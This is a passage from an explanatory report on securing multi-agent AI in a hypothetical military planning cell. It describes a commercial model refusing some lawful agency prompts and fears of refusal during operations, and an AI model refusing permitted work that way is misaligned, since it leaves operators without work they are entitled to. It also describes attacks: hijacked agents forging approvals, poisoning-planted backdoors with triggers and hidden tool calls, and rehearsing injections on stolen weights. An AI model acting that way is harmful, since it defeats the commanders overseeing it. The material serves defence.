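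Training a model to ignore hostile instructions does little against an attack that contains no instructions. A fixed program would probably have given that agent less room to improvise harmful actions, though it would also have failed more often when something unexpected but harmless happened. In the invented cell, the tasking agent has few possible actions, so it can follow a fixed program and refer anything unusual to a person. The reader agent needs more freedom because nobody can predict what captured papers will look like. That freedom is safe only if the agent has no tools that could do serious damage.

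## Limiting what each agent may do

The designers of the invented planning cell should assume that an enemy will eventually control one of its agents, and should decide in advance how much harm that agent could do. *Delegation Without Trust* (Dantuluri and Sundi, 2026) turns this assumption into a test. A system passes if an attacker who controls everything an agent's model writes still cannot exceed the authority people gave that agent. The underlying principle is least privilege, which means giving each agent only the access its current task needs.

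### The confused deputy

An agent with little access can still do harm if a more powerful agent acts on its requests. Security engineers call the powerful agent a confused deputy, because it uses its authority for someone who lacks it. *Proof-of-Continuity* (2026) gives the classic case, which predates AI agents. A compiler, a program that translates code, had permission to write in a protected directory because it kept its usage statistics there, and the same directory held the billing file. A user with no right to change that file asked the compiler to save output under the file's name, and the compiler overwrote the bills. The user didn't need a stolen password, because the system checked only the compiler's permission to write the file, not the user's.

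In the invented cell, only the tasking agent can send orders. But an enemy who hijacked the reader agent could make it tell the tasking agent that the commander had approved a new convoy route. If the tasking agent accepted that message as proof of approval, the enemy could redirect convoys using the reader agent, which has no permission to send orders. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that language models are particularly prone to accepting such claims because developers generally do not train them to question the authority behind a prompt. It also describes a variant in which an agent that lacks a permission launches a new agent that has it.

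The Five Eyes guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describes an insider outside the privileged IT group who asks an update agent to install a security patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its own permissions allow it. To prevent this, the software has to check the requester's authority as well as the agent's.

### Six controls, from identity to separate roles

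The guidance recommends several controls that build on one another. The first is a cryptographic identity for each agent, which the agent proves with its own secret key. If the five agents in the invented cell shared one key, a hijacked reader could pose as the tasking agent. Separate keys add almost no delay by themselves, but checking them on each message takes time. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes authentication, which establishes who is asking, from authorization, which establishes whether they may do what they ask. Separate keys provide only authentication, which a hijacked agent still passes.

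A registry lists the permitted agents and their roles, and the software refuses any agent not listed. The invented cell's registry has five entries. By regularly comparing the registry with the agents actually running, staff can find an extra agent launched by a hijacked one, or an orphaned agent still running after its supervisor stopped. Looking up an entry should take negligible time, but if the headquarters needs a sixth agent in a hurry, it has to wait for someone with authority to register it.

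For messages, the guidance recommends mutual TLS, which uses the same encryption as websites but requires both ends to prove their identity. This prevents an intruder on the network from forging or altering what the fusion agent sends to the planner. It should add a few milliseconds per message, as Paul and Nandy found for signing. Neither mutual TLS nor signing stops a hijacked agent from sending false messages under its own identity.

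The next control is to check permission at every action instead of only at start-up, so that a hijacked agent cannot keep using a permission that should have lapsed. Surapani and colleagues place the check at the moment an agent calls a tool, when the requester, the action and its target are all known. Ordinary software outside the model has to make the check, because a hijacked model would approve its own requests. If the invented cell's reader tries to use the order-sending tool, this software refuses the request, whatever reason the reader gives. Dantuluri and Sundi measured about 2.6 microseconds per check on a laptop. A check on a distant server would take much longer, so a headquarters would want to run this software on site.

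Delegated permissions should also expire. When the commander of the invented cell approves a route, the software could issue a token, a digital permit that lets the tasking agent send that one order to that one transport company before six o'clock. If the hijacked reader then claims that the commander has approved something else, the claim has no effect because no token comes with it. An agent that passes work to another can narrow the token's permissions but never widen them. Each token exchange took 5.4 microseconds in Dantuluri and Sundi's software. The significant delay comes when a task overruns and the agent must wait for a busy commander to renew the permission. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* adds that withdrawing a permission must interrupt work already under way, which matters when staff revoke a compromised agent's permissions during operations.

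Finally, the guidance separates the roles of reader, orchestrator and actuator, the agent that acts. In the invented cell, the reader opens outside documents but can change only its own summaries. The planner can assign work but cannot send orders. The tasking agent can send orders but never opens outside documents. An enemy who gets in through a document must therefore influence at least one more agent to have any effect outside the headquarters. This is probably the slowest of the six controls, because each extra handover needs another model response, which can take seconds.

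Dantuluri and Sundi combined most of these controls in one program and simulated 2,000 cases of delegation in an environment with 8,100 possible actions. When agents passed along one broad credential, a compromised subordinate agent could take any of the 8,100 actions. With the program in place, it could take only the actions its assigned task required, an average of 1.5. That result follows almost directly from the design, and both researchers work for VotalAI, which sells a product based on the same principles. The program also accepted a stolen token if the thief could also present the victim agent's identity.

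Their survey of four widely used frameworks is more informative. Three of them, LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen, do not restrict delegated authority by default, and the fourth, the Model Context Protocol, restricts it only partly. A contractor who builds a command system on any of them has to add the missing controls.

Even when all six controls work, an agent can still do its own job badly. The planner can draft a bad plan and the tasking agent can send a bad order, because each has permission to do so. A person or another system has to judge the content of the plans and orders.

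### Approval by several agents

One option is to have several agents check each plan and follow the majority. Suppose that the invented cell has five checkers instead of one, that each is wrong 10% of the time, and that their errors are independent. The majority is wrong when three, four or five of them are wrong:

- Exactly three: 10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² = 0.81%
- Exactly four: 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 = 0.045%
- All five: 0.1⁵ = 0.001%

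If five checkers are each wrong 10% of the time and fail independently, their majority is wrong 0.86% of the time, less than a tenth of one checker's error rate. But if all five run on the same model and always fail together, the majority is wrong 10% of the time, and the other four checkers add expense without reducing errors.

Models from different companies fall between these extremes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models both answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. This happened more often with models from the same developer and with more accurate models.

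Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found the same problem in models that judge which of two responses is better. They created ten judges by running five open-weight models with two prompt styles each. The average correlation between the judges' errors was 0.21, and they estimated that the ten provided about as much information as 3.5 independent judges. Three leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were right 91 to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

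For a rough calculation for the invented cell, suppose that all five checkers give the same answer in a certain share of cases and err independently in the rest. That share then equals the correlation between any two checkers' errors. The majority is wrong 2.8% of the time at a correlation of 0.21 and 6.0% of the time at 0.56. Five checkers from competing companies might therefore remove less than half of a single checker's errors.

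A majority vote among models can be less accurate than the best model alone. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. Mixing strong models with weaker ones makes errors more independent, but it didn't reliably improve the vote in tests by Hossain and colleagues. Their mixed group of 11 models was less accurate than the three leading models on one dataset (91.5% against 93.3%) and more accurate on another (71.3% against 68.0%).

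These figures concern ordinary mistakes. An enemy would look for an input that misleads every checker at once, and checkers that read the same false summary may all approve the same bad plan even if they run on different models. Giving each checker the original documents would help, but would also expose each one to hostile text. Ordinary software could more safely do some of the checking, such as whether the trucks have enough fuel for the route.

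A stricter rule would let any single checker block a plan. If the checkers' errors are independent, a bad plan would then pass only 0.001% of the time. But if each checker also wrongly rejects 10% of good plans, the cell would block 41% of good plans.

### What a human approver can catch

People and models make different mistakes, so human approval is useful even after five agents have agreed. A commander may know that a patrol drove through the village this morning and saw no air-defence battery. Text written to hijack a language model also does not work on a person.

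But the approver needs time. O'Connor's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran. One person approving all of them without a break would have had 86 seconds for each. The campaign later settled at 300 to 500 targets a day, according to a CSIS figure in Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026). That pace would allow three to five minutes per target. NDTV's *'Let AI Do It'* describes a goal of identifying 1,000 objects as friend or foe within an hour, or 3.6 seconds each.

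These figures are more useful for estimating how many reviewers a headquarters needs than as actual review times, because many people share the work. If a careful review takes ten minutes, 500 recommendations a day require 83 hours of work, or seven people on 12-hour shifts. At 1,000 recommendations an hour, 167 people would have to be reviewing at any moment. Counts of targets struck also understate the work, because reviewers must read the recommendations they reject.

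Human reviewers can run short of attention as well as time. Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, but that figure alone proves little because most of the requests are probably harmless. In an Anthropic test reported by the software site Hyrax, human testers stopped only 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. They stopped about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, while an automatic classifier stopped 89% throughout. Anthropic used this comparison to justify replacing manual review by default, and programmers do different work from staff officers, but there is little reason to think that officers don't tire too.

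*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats human attention as limited. A reviewer can read every request when there are five a day, but starts approving by habit when there are 500. An enemy could hide one harmful request among hundreds of harmless ones or, as *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) points out, get an agent to present it as urgent.

### Automation bias

Even rested reviewers may suffer from automation bias, the tendency to rely on an automated system more than its accuracy justifies. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether each of ten partly hidden aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's. In most rounds they then received a recommendation, right or wrong at random, and could change their answer. The recommendation came from an AI or a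 human analyst, and the source was described as either extensively tested or still in testing.

Participants with the least background in AI had a 20% chance of changing their answer after AI advice. The chance was 25% for people with somewhat more background and 16% for those with the most. These rates cover both good and bad advice, so they measure how willing people were to follow an AI, not how often they were wrong. Still, they suggest that a brief introduction to AI could make staff trust it more without making them better at judging its advice.

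Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public from the original experiment who were of similar age and education. In the easier rounds where the AI contradicted a participant's first answer, cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9% of the time and the public 9.0%. Counting only the rounds where the AI was wrong, and adjusting for differences between the groups, the rates were 8.3% and 18.2%. Both groups also rejected correct advice in about 45% of the cases where the AI contradicted them.

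The result is encouraging, but it doesn't establish that military training made the difference, because the two surveys took place three years apart and the cadets knew more about AI. Horowitz told Defense One that the cadets' training is probably not representative of the average military. Kahn and colleagues cite earlier research in which people made more of these errors when the automation was consistently accurate. If that holds here, a commander is most likely to miss a hijacked plan after coming to trust a system that has been right for months.

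Too little trust in an automated system can also kill people. Kahn and colleagues write that in 1988 the combat system of the USS *Vincennes* correctly identified an Iranian aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew rejected the identification and shot the aircraft down.

### A reviewer who sees only what the system shows

Participants in these experiments could look at the aircraft themselves, but the commander of the invented cell sees a map and a paragraph, both produced by agents that an enemy may control. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) tested approval screens and found that most of the fall in unsafe approvals came simply from showing reviewers the evidence. Adding a summary of the action's consequences seemed to reduce unsafe approvals further and speed up decisions, though with wide uncertainty. The paper warns that a confident but wrong summary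 could create automation bias. Half of the requests were malicious, and reviewers who rarely see an attack would probably be less alert than those in the experiment.

Approvers may also see a command without seeing what it will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of problems involving agents and users' files. Weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them, including 31 in which the approval request did not show the effect on the files. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) proposes tying each approval to the action's real effect, which trusted software would display.

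In the invented cell, a program outside the agents' control would read the order that the tasking agent is about to send and show the commander the unit, road and time. The commander's approval would apply only to that order, so a hijacked agent could not change the road afterwards. The commander should also be able to open the original report from storage that the agents cannot alter, although this will not reveal whether the report itself is false.

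### Matching approval to the consequences

Approving every action would give away much of the speed that armed forces want from this software, but most actions do not need a person's approval. The Five Eyes guidance advises classifying actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility. It suggests approval by several agents for moderate stakes, and by several agents and a person for high stakes. The invented cell might apply this as follows:

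| Action | Can staff undo it? | Approval |
|---|---|---|
| Search stored reports | Nothing to undo | Automatic permission check |
| Add a battery to the map | Yes, if they notice the error | One checker, with later spot checks by an analyst |
| Reserve trucks and fuel | Usually, with some delay | Several checkers |
| Order a convoy to move | Only until it leaves | Several checkers and the commander |

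Suppose this cell proposes 1,000 actions in a 12-hour shift. An officer who had to approve them all would have 43 seconds for each. If 90% were routine and did not need the officer's approval, the officer would have about seven minutes for each of the remaining 100. That share is plausible, at least in civilian work. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer's prototype that automatically approved about 90% of an agent's actions and sent sensitive ones to a person.

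Some actions are both urgent and irreversible, such as firing at an incoming missile. A commander can approve these in advance for a limited area and period, and an expiring token can enforce those limits. Approving actions in advance removes case-by-case judgement, so it suits narrow defensive tasks better than choosing targets. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) advised organisations in July to give agents more autonomy only as their confidence and assurance measures mature.

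The system's designers or operators must decide which actions need approval, since a hijacked agent would label its own actions as routine. They must also watch for actions that are harmless individually but harmful together. Surapani and colleagues list limiting such combinations among the main unsolved problems in controlling agents. In the invented cell, ten fuel reservations could each pass the checkers but together leave a brigade unable to move. The software should therefore also limit how much fuel the agents can reserve in a day without asking the commander.

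## Securing models, tools and suppliers

Permission checks and human approval restrain agents while they run, but an enemy can also corrupt a model, tool or update before the headquarters installs it, or steal a model to study it.

Data poisoning means corrupting a model's training data to change its behaviour. Developers train language models on huge collections of text from the public web, where anyone can publish. A poisoner usually wants to create a backdoor, which is harmful behaviour that appears only in response to a certain phrase or circumstance, called a trigger. Ordinary testing will probably miss a backdoor because the testers don't know which trigger to try.

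### How much poisoned data an attacker needs

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports that it takes roughly the same number of poisoned documents to plant a backdoor in a large model as in a small one. Earlier research assumed that a poisoner had to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make the largest models very hard to poison. The team, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights each, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked on models of every size with 250, which made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training text.

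The planted backdoor made the model write gibberish when the trigger appeared. In the invented planning cell, an enemy could use such a backdoor to disable the reader agent, but the staff would notice at once. Souly and colleagues also poisoned the data used to fine-tune, or further train, an existing model so that a trigger made it comply with harmful requests. The number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share of the data.

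A year later, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) produced a more dangerous effect in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They poisoned 0.1% of the web text used to train three small models, then used only clean data to turn each model into an agent that operates a computer through typed commands. When the trigger appeared, the agent could issue a command that downloads and runs the attacker's program. The more effective trigger was a company's name in a file path, which might already be on the victim's computer. With that trigger, the largest model (4 billion weights) issued the command at least once in 32 tries on 92.7% of test prompts, and the smallest did so on 13.1%. When the trigger was a rare string planted in text the agent read, the largest model's rate was 10.5%.

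The 92.7% is therefore not the chance of success on a single try. The attack also used about 100 million tokens (word fragments) of poison, 240 times as many as the 250 documents in Souly and colleagues' gibberish attack. However, the largest model still issued the command in some cases when the poison was only 0.0005% of the text, or about 500,000 tokens, close to the amount in the gibberish attack. Larger models were more vulnerable, but a test of three small models cannot establish that the trend continues to the much larger ones a headquarters would use.

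Without the trigger, the poisoned agents almost never issued the command and did about as well as clean agents on ordinary tests, so a buyer comparing test scores would not have noticed the poisoning.

A backdoor can also leave the agent's visible answer unchanged. *SilentCall* (2026) studies open-weight agents that make a hidden tool call when an ordinary cue appears in their context, while giving the user the usual reply. In the invented cell, a reader agent with such a backdoor could send secret reports to an outside address and still write an accurate summary, so the commander would have no reason to object. Least privilege would stop this leak, but not a backdoor that corrupts an agent's permitted work, such as one that makes the planner choose worse roads when a particular unit is named.

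### Finding and removing a backdoor

Backdoor detection has improved. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes a Microsoft scanner that works without prior knowledge of the trigger or the planted behaviour. It detected 36 of 41 models with backdoors that produce a fixed output, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. That clean sample is small, since a scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in ten would still clear all 13 about a quarter of the time. None of the models had more than 14 billion weights. A hostile state that obtained the scanner could also test its own backdoors against it and use only those it misses.

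Another approach is to monitor the model's internal activity as it runs. In controlled experiments cited by the same work, simple detectors, including some trained without the trigger, almost always scored cases where a model was about to misbehave higher than normal ones. A headquarters could use such a detector to halt an agent, but only with access to the model's internals, which a commercial supplier may refuse. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a method that finds prompts that resemble the trigger but do not activate the backdoor. These prompts give an investigator a lead but do not prove that a backdoor exists.

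Sources disagree about how well backdoors can be removed. *Be Kind, Rewrite* (2026) states that nobody yet knows how to remove them effectively once a model has learned them in fine-tuning. *Compositional Threat Analysis* reports that specialised training has weakened backdoors in some test models without anyone knowing the trigger, but it agrees that ordinary safety training is unreliable for this purpose. A headquarters that suspects a backdoor should therefore probably replace the model, which is much easier if it has already tested another.

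Preventing poisoning is mostly up to the developer, who can filter the training text and record where it came from. Filters will miss some poisoned documents, since Hu and colleagues' most effective ones looked like ordinary prose. Armed forces can also poison their own models by accident, for example by fine-tuning them on an intelligence archive that includes documents their enemies wrote.

### What a thief gains from stolen weights

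Suppose an enemy with stolen weights wants the invented cell's reader agent to leave an air-defence battery out of a summary. The enemy can test thousands of hostile documents on its private copy and send only the one that works best, so the headquarters never sees the failed attempts that would have warned it. The enemy can also calculate which changes in wording affect the output most, which is much harder through a supplier's service. The 250 or so rewrites that attackers needed against the PIPETTE defence would take only some computing time.

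An enemy can't reproduce the whole cell from the weights alone. Its rehearsals will be less accurate without the agents' instructions, tool descriptions and permission rules, so these need protection as well. Replacing the model also makes a stolen copy less useful, though the headquarters then has to test the new one.

Organisations can protect weights by encrypting them, limiting who can reach them, and using hardware that decrypts them only for approved software. They can also slow theft over the network by limiting outgoing traffic. A model with a trillion weights stored at one byte each fills a terabyte, which takes more than nine days to copy at 10 megabits per second. But a traffic limit doesn't stop an insider with a portable drive or soldiers who capture a server near the front, so each site that holds a copy also needs physical protection.

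A digital signature on the weights file protects against someone altering the model after its release. It can't reveal whether the model learned from poisoned data before the developer signed it.

### Tools, updates and component records

Ordinary software is also part of the supply chain. The invented planner's route calculator might contain dozens of components from outside developers, and an enemy who compromises one of them could reach the cell's systems through the next update. The headquarters can delay updates to test them, but known flaws then stay open longer. Urgent security fixes therefore need a faster test than new features.

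Agents add another weak point because they read descriptions of their tools. Even CaMeL's planning model reads them. A compromised update from a supplier could put hostile text in these descriptions, so staff should review changes to them as carefully as changes to code.

A software bill of materials lists the components in a program. If a component turns out to be compromised, staff can search these lists to find every affected system. The lists do not establish that any component is safe.

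The Pentagon extended this practice to AI in an instruction that took effect on 8 September 2026. According to MeriTalk, the instruction treats AI-written code as unverified and requires review and security testing at least similar to that for code written by people. A person must approve AI-generated changes to functions critical to security or safety. Developers may not put non-public department information into AI tools unless the tools are approved and run on department systems. Teams must also record the models, versions and significant datasets they used to generate or test software.

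These records will help trace faulty code to the model that wrote it, but a model's name and version don't show whether someone poisoned its training data. The instruction also tells teams to reuse existing software before writing anything new. This saves work and lets many teams benefit from one careful review, but a flaw in a shared component then affects more systems.

### Where to run the model

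An armed force can use a commercial model in the supplier's cloud, install one on its own classified network, or run an open-weight model itself.

| Choice | Exposure | Upkeep | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial model in the supplier's cloud | Data leaves the force's network, and a break-in at the supplier may reach it | The supplier does most of the work | The supplier can change, filter or withdraw the service |
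| Commercial model on a classified network | Data stays inside, but more sites must guard the weights | The force and its contractors test and install each new model | The supplier cannot change an installed copy, but sets contract terms and trains the next version |
| Open-weight model run by the force | Data stays inside, but the enemy can download the same weights | The force has to provide its own testing, safeguards and specialists | The force can inspect and alter the model, and no supplier can withdraw it |

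The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes in unusual detail how a commercial model ran on Pentagon systems. Anthropic supplied a version of Claude for national security users but could not see their prompts, or alter or shut down the model once it was installed. The Pentagon and its cloud providers tested each new model before use. In 2025, by contrast, the U.S. Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ordinary commercial version, which refused some of the agency's prompts until Anthropic and its partners resolved the problem.

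American forces have fewer open-weight models to choose from. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026), section 1532 of that law bars the Pentagon from using AI from China, Russia, Iran or North Korea without a case-by-case waiver. The open-weight models in Gray Swan's results were also much easier to hijack than the leading commercial ones.

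A commercial model on a classified network looks like the best choice for the invented cell's reader agent, because this agent faces the most hostile text. An open-weight model could serve as a reserve if links fail.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

A supplier that cannot access an installed model can still disagree with its customer about how to use it. In late 2025 the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its contract restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. It argued that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably, and that existing law did not address the surveillance AI makes possible.

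The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws on 3 March 2026, and two days later gave its offices 180 days to remove Claude. In its memorandum, the Pentagon warned that Anthropic might disable or alter the model during a military operation, and that the model might contain hidden biases or backdoors. An official also said Anthropic had offered exceptions to its limits only if the Pentagon called for permission in real time. Commanders could hardly rely on such an arrangement in combat.

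Anthropic replied that it had no access to installed models, and the government did not dispute this in the California case. According to Anthropic's brief in a parallel case, quoted in Law&Crime's *Judges to decide if Pete Hegseth's 'retreat' should doom 'textbook retaliation' campaign*, the government then raised the fear that Anthropic might secretly build limits into a future model before delivery and that the Pentagon's tests might miss them.

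Research on backdoors suggests that tests could miss such limits. But this is true of any supplier's model, and the Pentagon conceded in California that Claude was no riskier than other "black box" models. Its remaining argument was that it could not trust Anthropic, citing the refusals at the CDC and an Anthropic executive's questions about Claude's use in an operation. Anthropic's chief executive had told the department before the designation that the company had no objection to that use, and had offered to help the department move to another supplier.

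The courts reached different results under the two laws. On 27 August the California court ruled for Anthropic, finding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against it for its criticism. The law in that case concerns sabotage by an adversary. On 25 September, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit voted two to one to uphold the exclusion under the other law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that, in the majority's view, this law requires no hostile motive, and a reasonable fear that Claude might refuse to work during operations was enough. The dissenting judge thought the law required malicious intent.

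The appeals ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude and barring contractors from using it in Pentagon work, but does not ban it across the government, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October. Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that the government opposed the request on 18 November. Morse (2026) argues in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court will probably agree to rehear the case.

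Whoever wins, a headquarters can't count on replacing a model quickly, since the Pentagon allowed itself six months. The invented cell would depend less on one supplier if its tools and permission rules worked with models from two, and if its staff tested both in advance. Staff should also test whether the models refuse lawful tasks, because a refusal during an operation could leave the commander without a working planner, just as an enemy attack could.

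### What US law requires of the Pentagon and its suppliers

Congress addressed many of these weaknesses in the defence authorization act for 2026, which became law on 18 December 2025. One of the two main sections, reproduced in the AGORA database as *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025), requires a department-wide policy on AI security within 180 days, by 16 June 2026. The policy must cover prompt injection, tampering, model extraction and supply chain attacks, and set standards for testing and monitoring. The Pentagon also had to review its existing practices and report the gaps to the armed services committees by 31 August 2026.

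AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) is aimed at contractors. It requires a security framework that covers insider threats, data poisoning, tampering and theft, and that explicitly includes model weights. The Pentagon must then write the framework's best practices into its procurement rules. The strictest requirements, meant for the most capable systems, should give protection similar to that of national security systems. The Pentagon must also weigh the drawbacks of slowing AI development. A progress update to Congress was also due by 16 June, but the section sets no deadline for the framework. Neither section requires the Pentagon to publish what it sends to the committees, so contractors and outside researchers may not be able to judge the results.

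The 2027 act has not added anything yet. The full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had passed separate versions by October, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (Cooper and Burke, 2026). As of mid-November, Congress still had to negotiate and pass a final text, according to *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (Legal 500, 2026).

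A separate bill from Senators Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand would require more disclosure from companies with Pentagon AI deals worth at least $100 million. *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) reports that these companies would have to disclose who can access their model weights and certify at least every 90 days that the information they disclosed is still accurate. They would also have to report material vulnerabilities within seven days and national security incidents, such as the theft of weights, within 72 hours.

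The 72-hour period would start only when the company discovers the theft, so an enemy who copied the weights unnoticed could rehearse for months before anyone warned the headquarters. The $100 million threshold would also exempt many smaller suppliers, even if their tools run alongside the large companies' models.

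## Checking reports that an adversary may have falsified

A headquarters with a sound model, honest suppliers and strict permissions can still make a bad decision if an enemy feeds it false reports. In the invented planning cell, the false report of an air-defence battery contains no instructions to the agents, so the defences against prompt injection do not stop it. The agents draw a sensible conclusion from it, as a human analyst might.

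Ullah, Acharya and Khojasteh (2026), in *Consensus Within, Competition Between*, tested this kind of attack in a simple simulation. A language model acted as commander and assigned tasks to four defenders, who tried to keep two or four intruders out of an area for 40 seconds. One compromised defender misreported an intruder's position, but no message gave the model instructions. The commander accepted at least one false report in 55 of 60 runs. Intruders got through in 22 of those 60 runs, compared with 15 of 60 when all reports were honest, a difference that could be due to chance. With a much stronger model, GPT-6.1 Sol, as commander, intruders got through in 4 runs with false reports and 8 with honest ones.

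### Phantom ships and inflatable jets

Armed forces already falsify positions on a large scale. Merchant ships broadcast their location through the Automatic Identification System (AIS), usually as calculated by a satellite navigation receiver. Jamming disrupts the satellite signal, while spoofing makes the receiver report a false position. *Ships and planes are vulnerable to GPS jamming* (Hunt, 2026) reports that interference affected more than 1,100 commercial ships on 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, and that some appeared to be at airports or at a nuclear power plant. *Ship captains told to refresh navigation skills as Iran steps up jamming* (Harding, 2026) reports that by November up to 1,000 ships a day faced interference near the Strait of Hormuz, and shipping companies were retraining crews in traditional navigation.

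Software can easily reject a report that places a ship at an airport. In March, more plausible false reports showed ships off the United Arab Emirates sailing in straight lines toward the strait. According to *Electronic Fog of War* (Schuler, 2026), the tracking platform MarineTraffic recognised these tracks as false because they did not match the ships' reported headings and other movements.

Someone can also report a ship that does not exist. In November 2026 an Iranian supertanker called Khat Shekan seemed to pass the US naval blockade. gCaptain's *Fake Iran Tanker Highlights Uncertainty Around Hormuz Traffic* (2026) reports that the ship had no international registration number and no earlier voyages. Satellite images showed no such vessel, according to FleetLeaks' *Spoofed AIS Tanker Signal Poses as Iranian Ship at Hormuz* (2026).

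In Ukraine both sides use physical decoys. Večernji list's *Neugodno iznenađenje* reports that a Russian drone unit destroyed a mock-up F-16 in January 2026 and that some Russians celebrated it as a real one, though it had drooping wings and an air intake of the wrong shape. Better decoys are on sale. El Español's *Cazas de combate y tanques hinchables "low cost"* (2026) describes Chinese inflatable aircraft, tanks and air-defence systems that Russia uses. Some of the aircraft cost a few hundred dollars, and manufacturers advertise some models as also imitating heat and radio signals. Russian troops have also reportedly set up uniformed mannequins to distract drones that recognise targets with AI, but UNN's *Russians have begun placing soldier mannequins in the temporarily occupied territories* cautions that there is no reliable data on whether this works.

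None of these cases measures the effect on agents in a command system. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, noted in *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) that researchers had mostly fooled AI in laboratories, where they fully controlled the data, so their results may not carry over to operations.

### Where a report came from

The first check is whether a report came from its stated sender. A cryptographic signature can establish this, and would expose an outsider posing as an allied patrol. But a report can come from its stated sender and still be false. A ship with a spoofed receiver broadcasts the wrong position under its own name, and an honest ally can sign a report from an informant who lied.

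Ordinary software should verify the sender of each report and attach the result. According to *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026), models weigh evidence differently depending on where it is said to come from, even when nothing authenticates that claim. An enemy might therefore get a model to give a false report more weight by writing "confirmed by allied reconnaissance" at the top.

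The headquarters also needs a history of each report that records the original observation, its time and place, and every agent or person that has since changed the report. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of such records, describes graphs that link documents, claims, tool outputs and memory to the final action. The survey distinguishes sources that an agent only cites from those that support the claim. In the invented cell, an analyst could click on the battery to see the radar signal and report behind it.

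A case from spring 2026 suggests what such a history could prevent, although no enemy was involved. A US military analyst asked a chatbot about intelligence on a Chinese cargo ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with secret signals intelligence and wrongly concluded that the ship carried parts for nuclear weapons, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI 'almost started a war' between US and China*, which relays a CNN investigation. The analyst then used AI again to format the answer as a standard intelligence report. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* reports that aircraft were already in the air for a boarding when officials examined the report more closely and discovered how the analyst had produced it. If the report had included a history, they could have seen much earlier that its conclusion came from a chatbot and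 not from an observation.

### Three reports or one

Suppose the cell must judge whether the enemy will attack the convoy's usual road tonight. Based on past experience, the chance is 5%, or odds of 1 to 19. The cell has three sensors, each of which detects 90% of attacks and raises a false alarm on 10% of nights without an attack. A sensor is therefore nine times as likely to give a warning when an attack is coming as when it isn't, so by Bayes' rule each independent warning multiplies the odds of an attack by nine.

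| Evidence | Odds of an attack | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| No warning | 1 to 19 | 5% |
| One warning | 9 to 19 | 32% |
| Two independent warnings | 81 to 19 | 81% |
| Three independent warnings | 729 to 19 | 97% |
| Three copies of one warning | 9 to 19 | 32% |

If all three reports repeat one source, the second and third add no evidence. Even 32% is too high if the enemy might have forged that source. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the enemy planted the warning, whether or not it plans to attack. The warning is then only 4.8 times as likely when an attack is coming as when one is not (0.91 divided by 0.19), and the probability of an attack falls to 20%.

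Many reports are only partly independent of each other. Three analysts who watch the same blurred video make some separate mistakes, but the video's flaws mislead all of them. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) models such cases. Under its model, with the invented cell's numbers and a correlation of 0.5 between the analysts' errors, the chance of an attack is about 46%. Treating the three reports as independent would make the commander far too confident, but counting them as one would discard some information.

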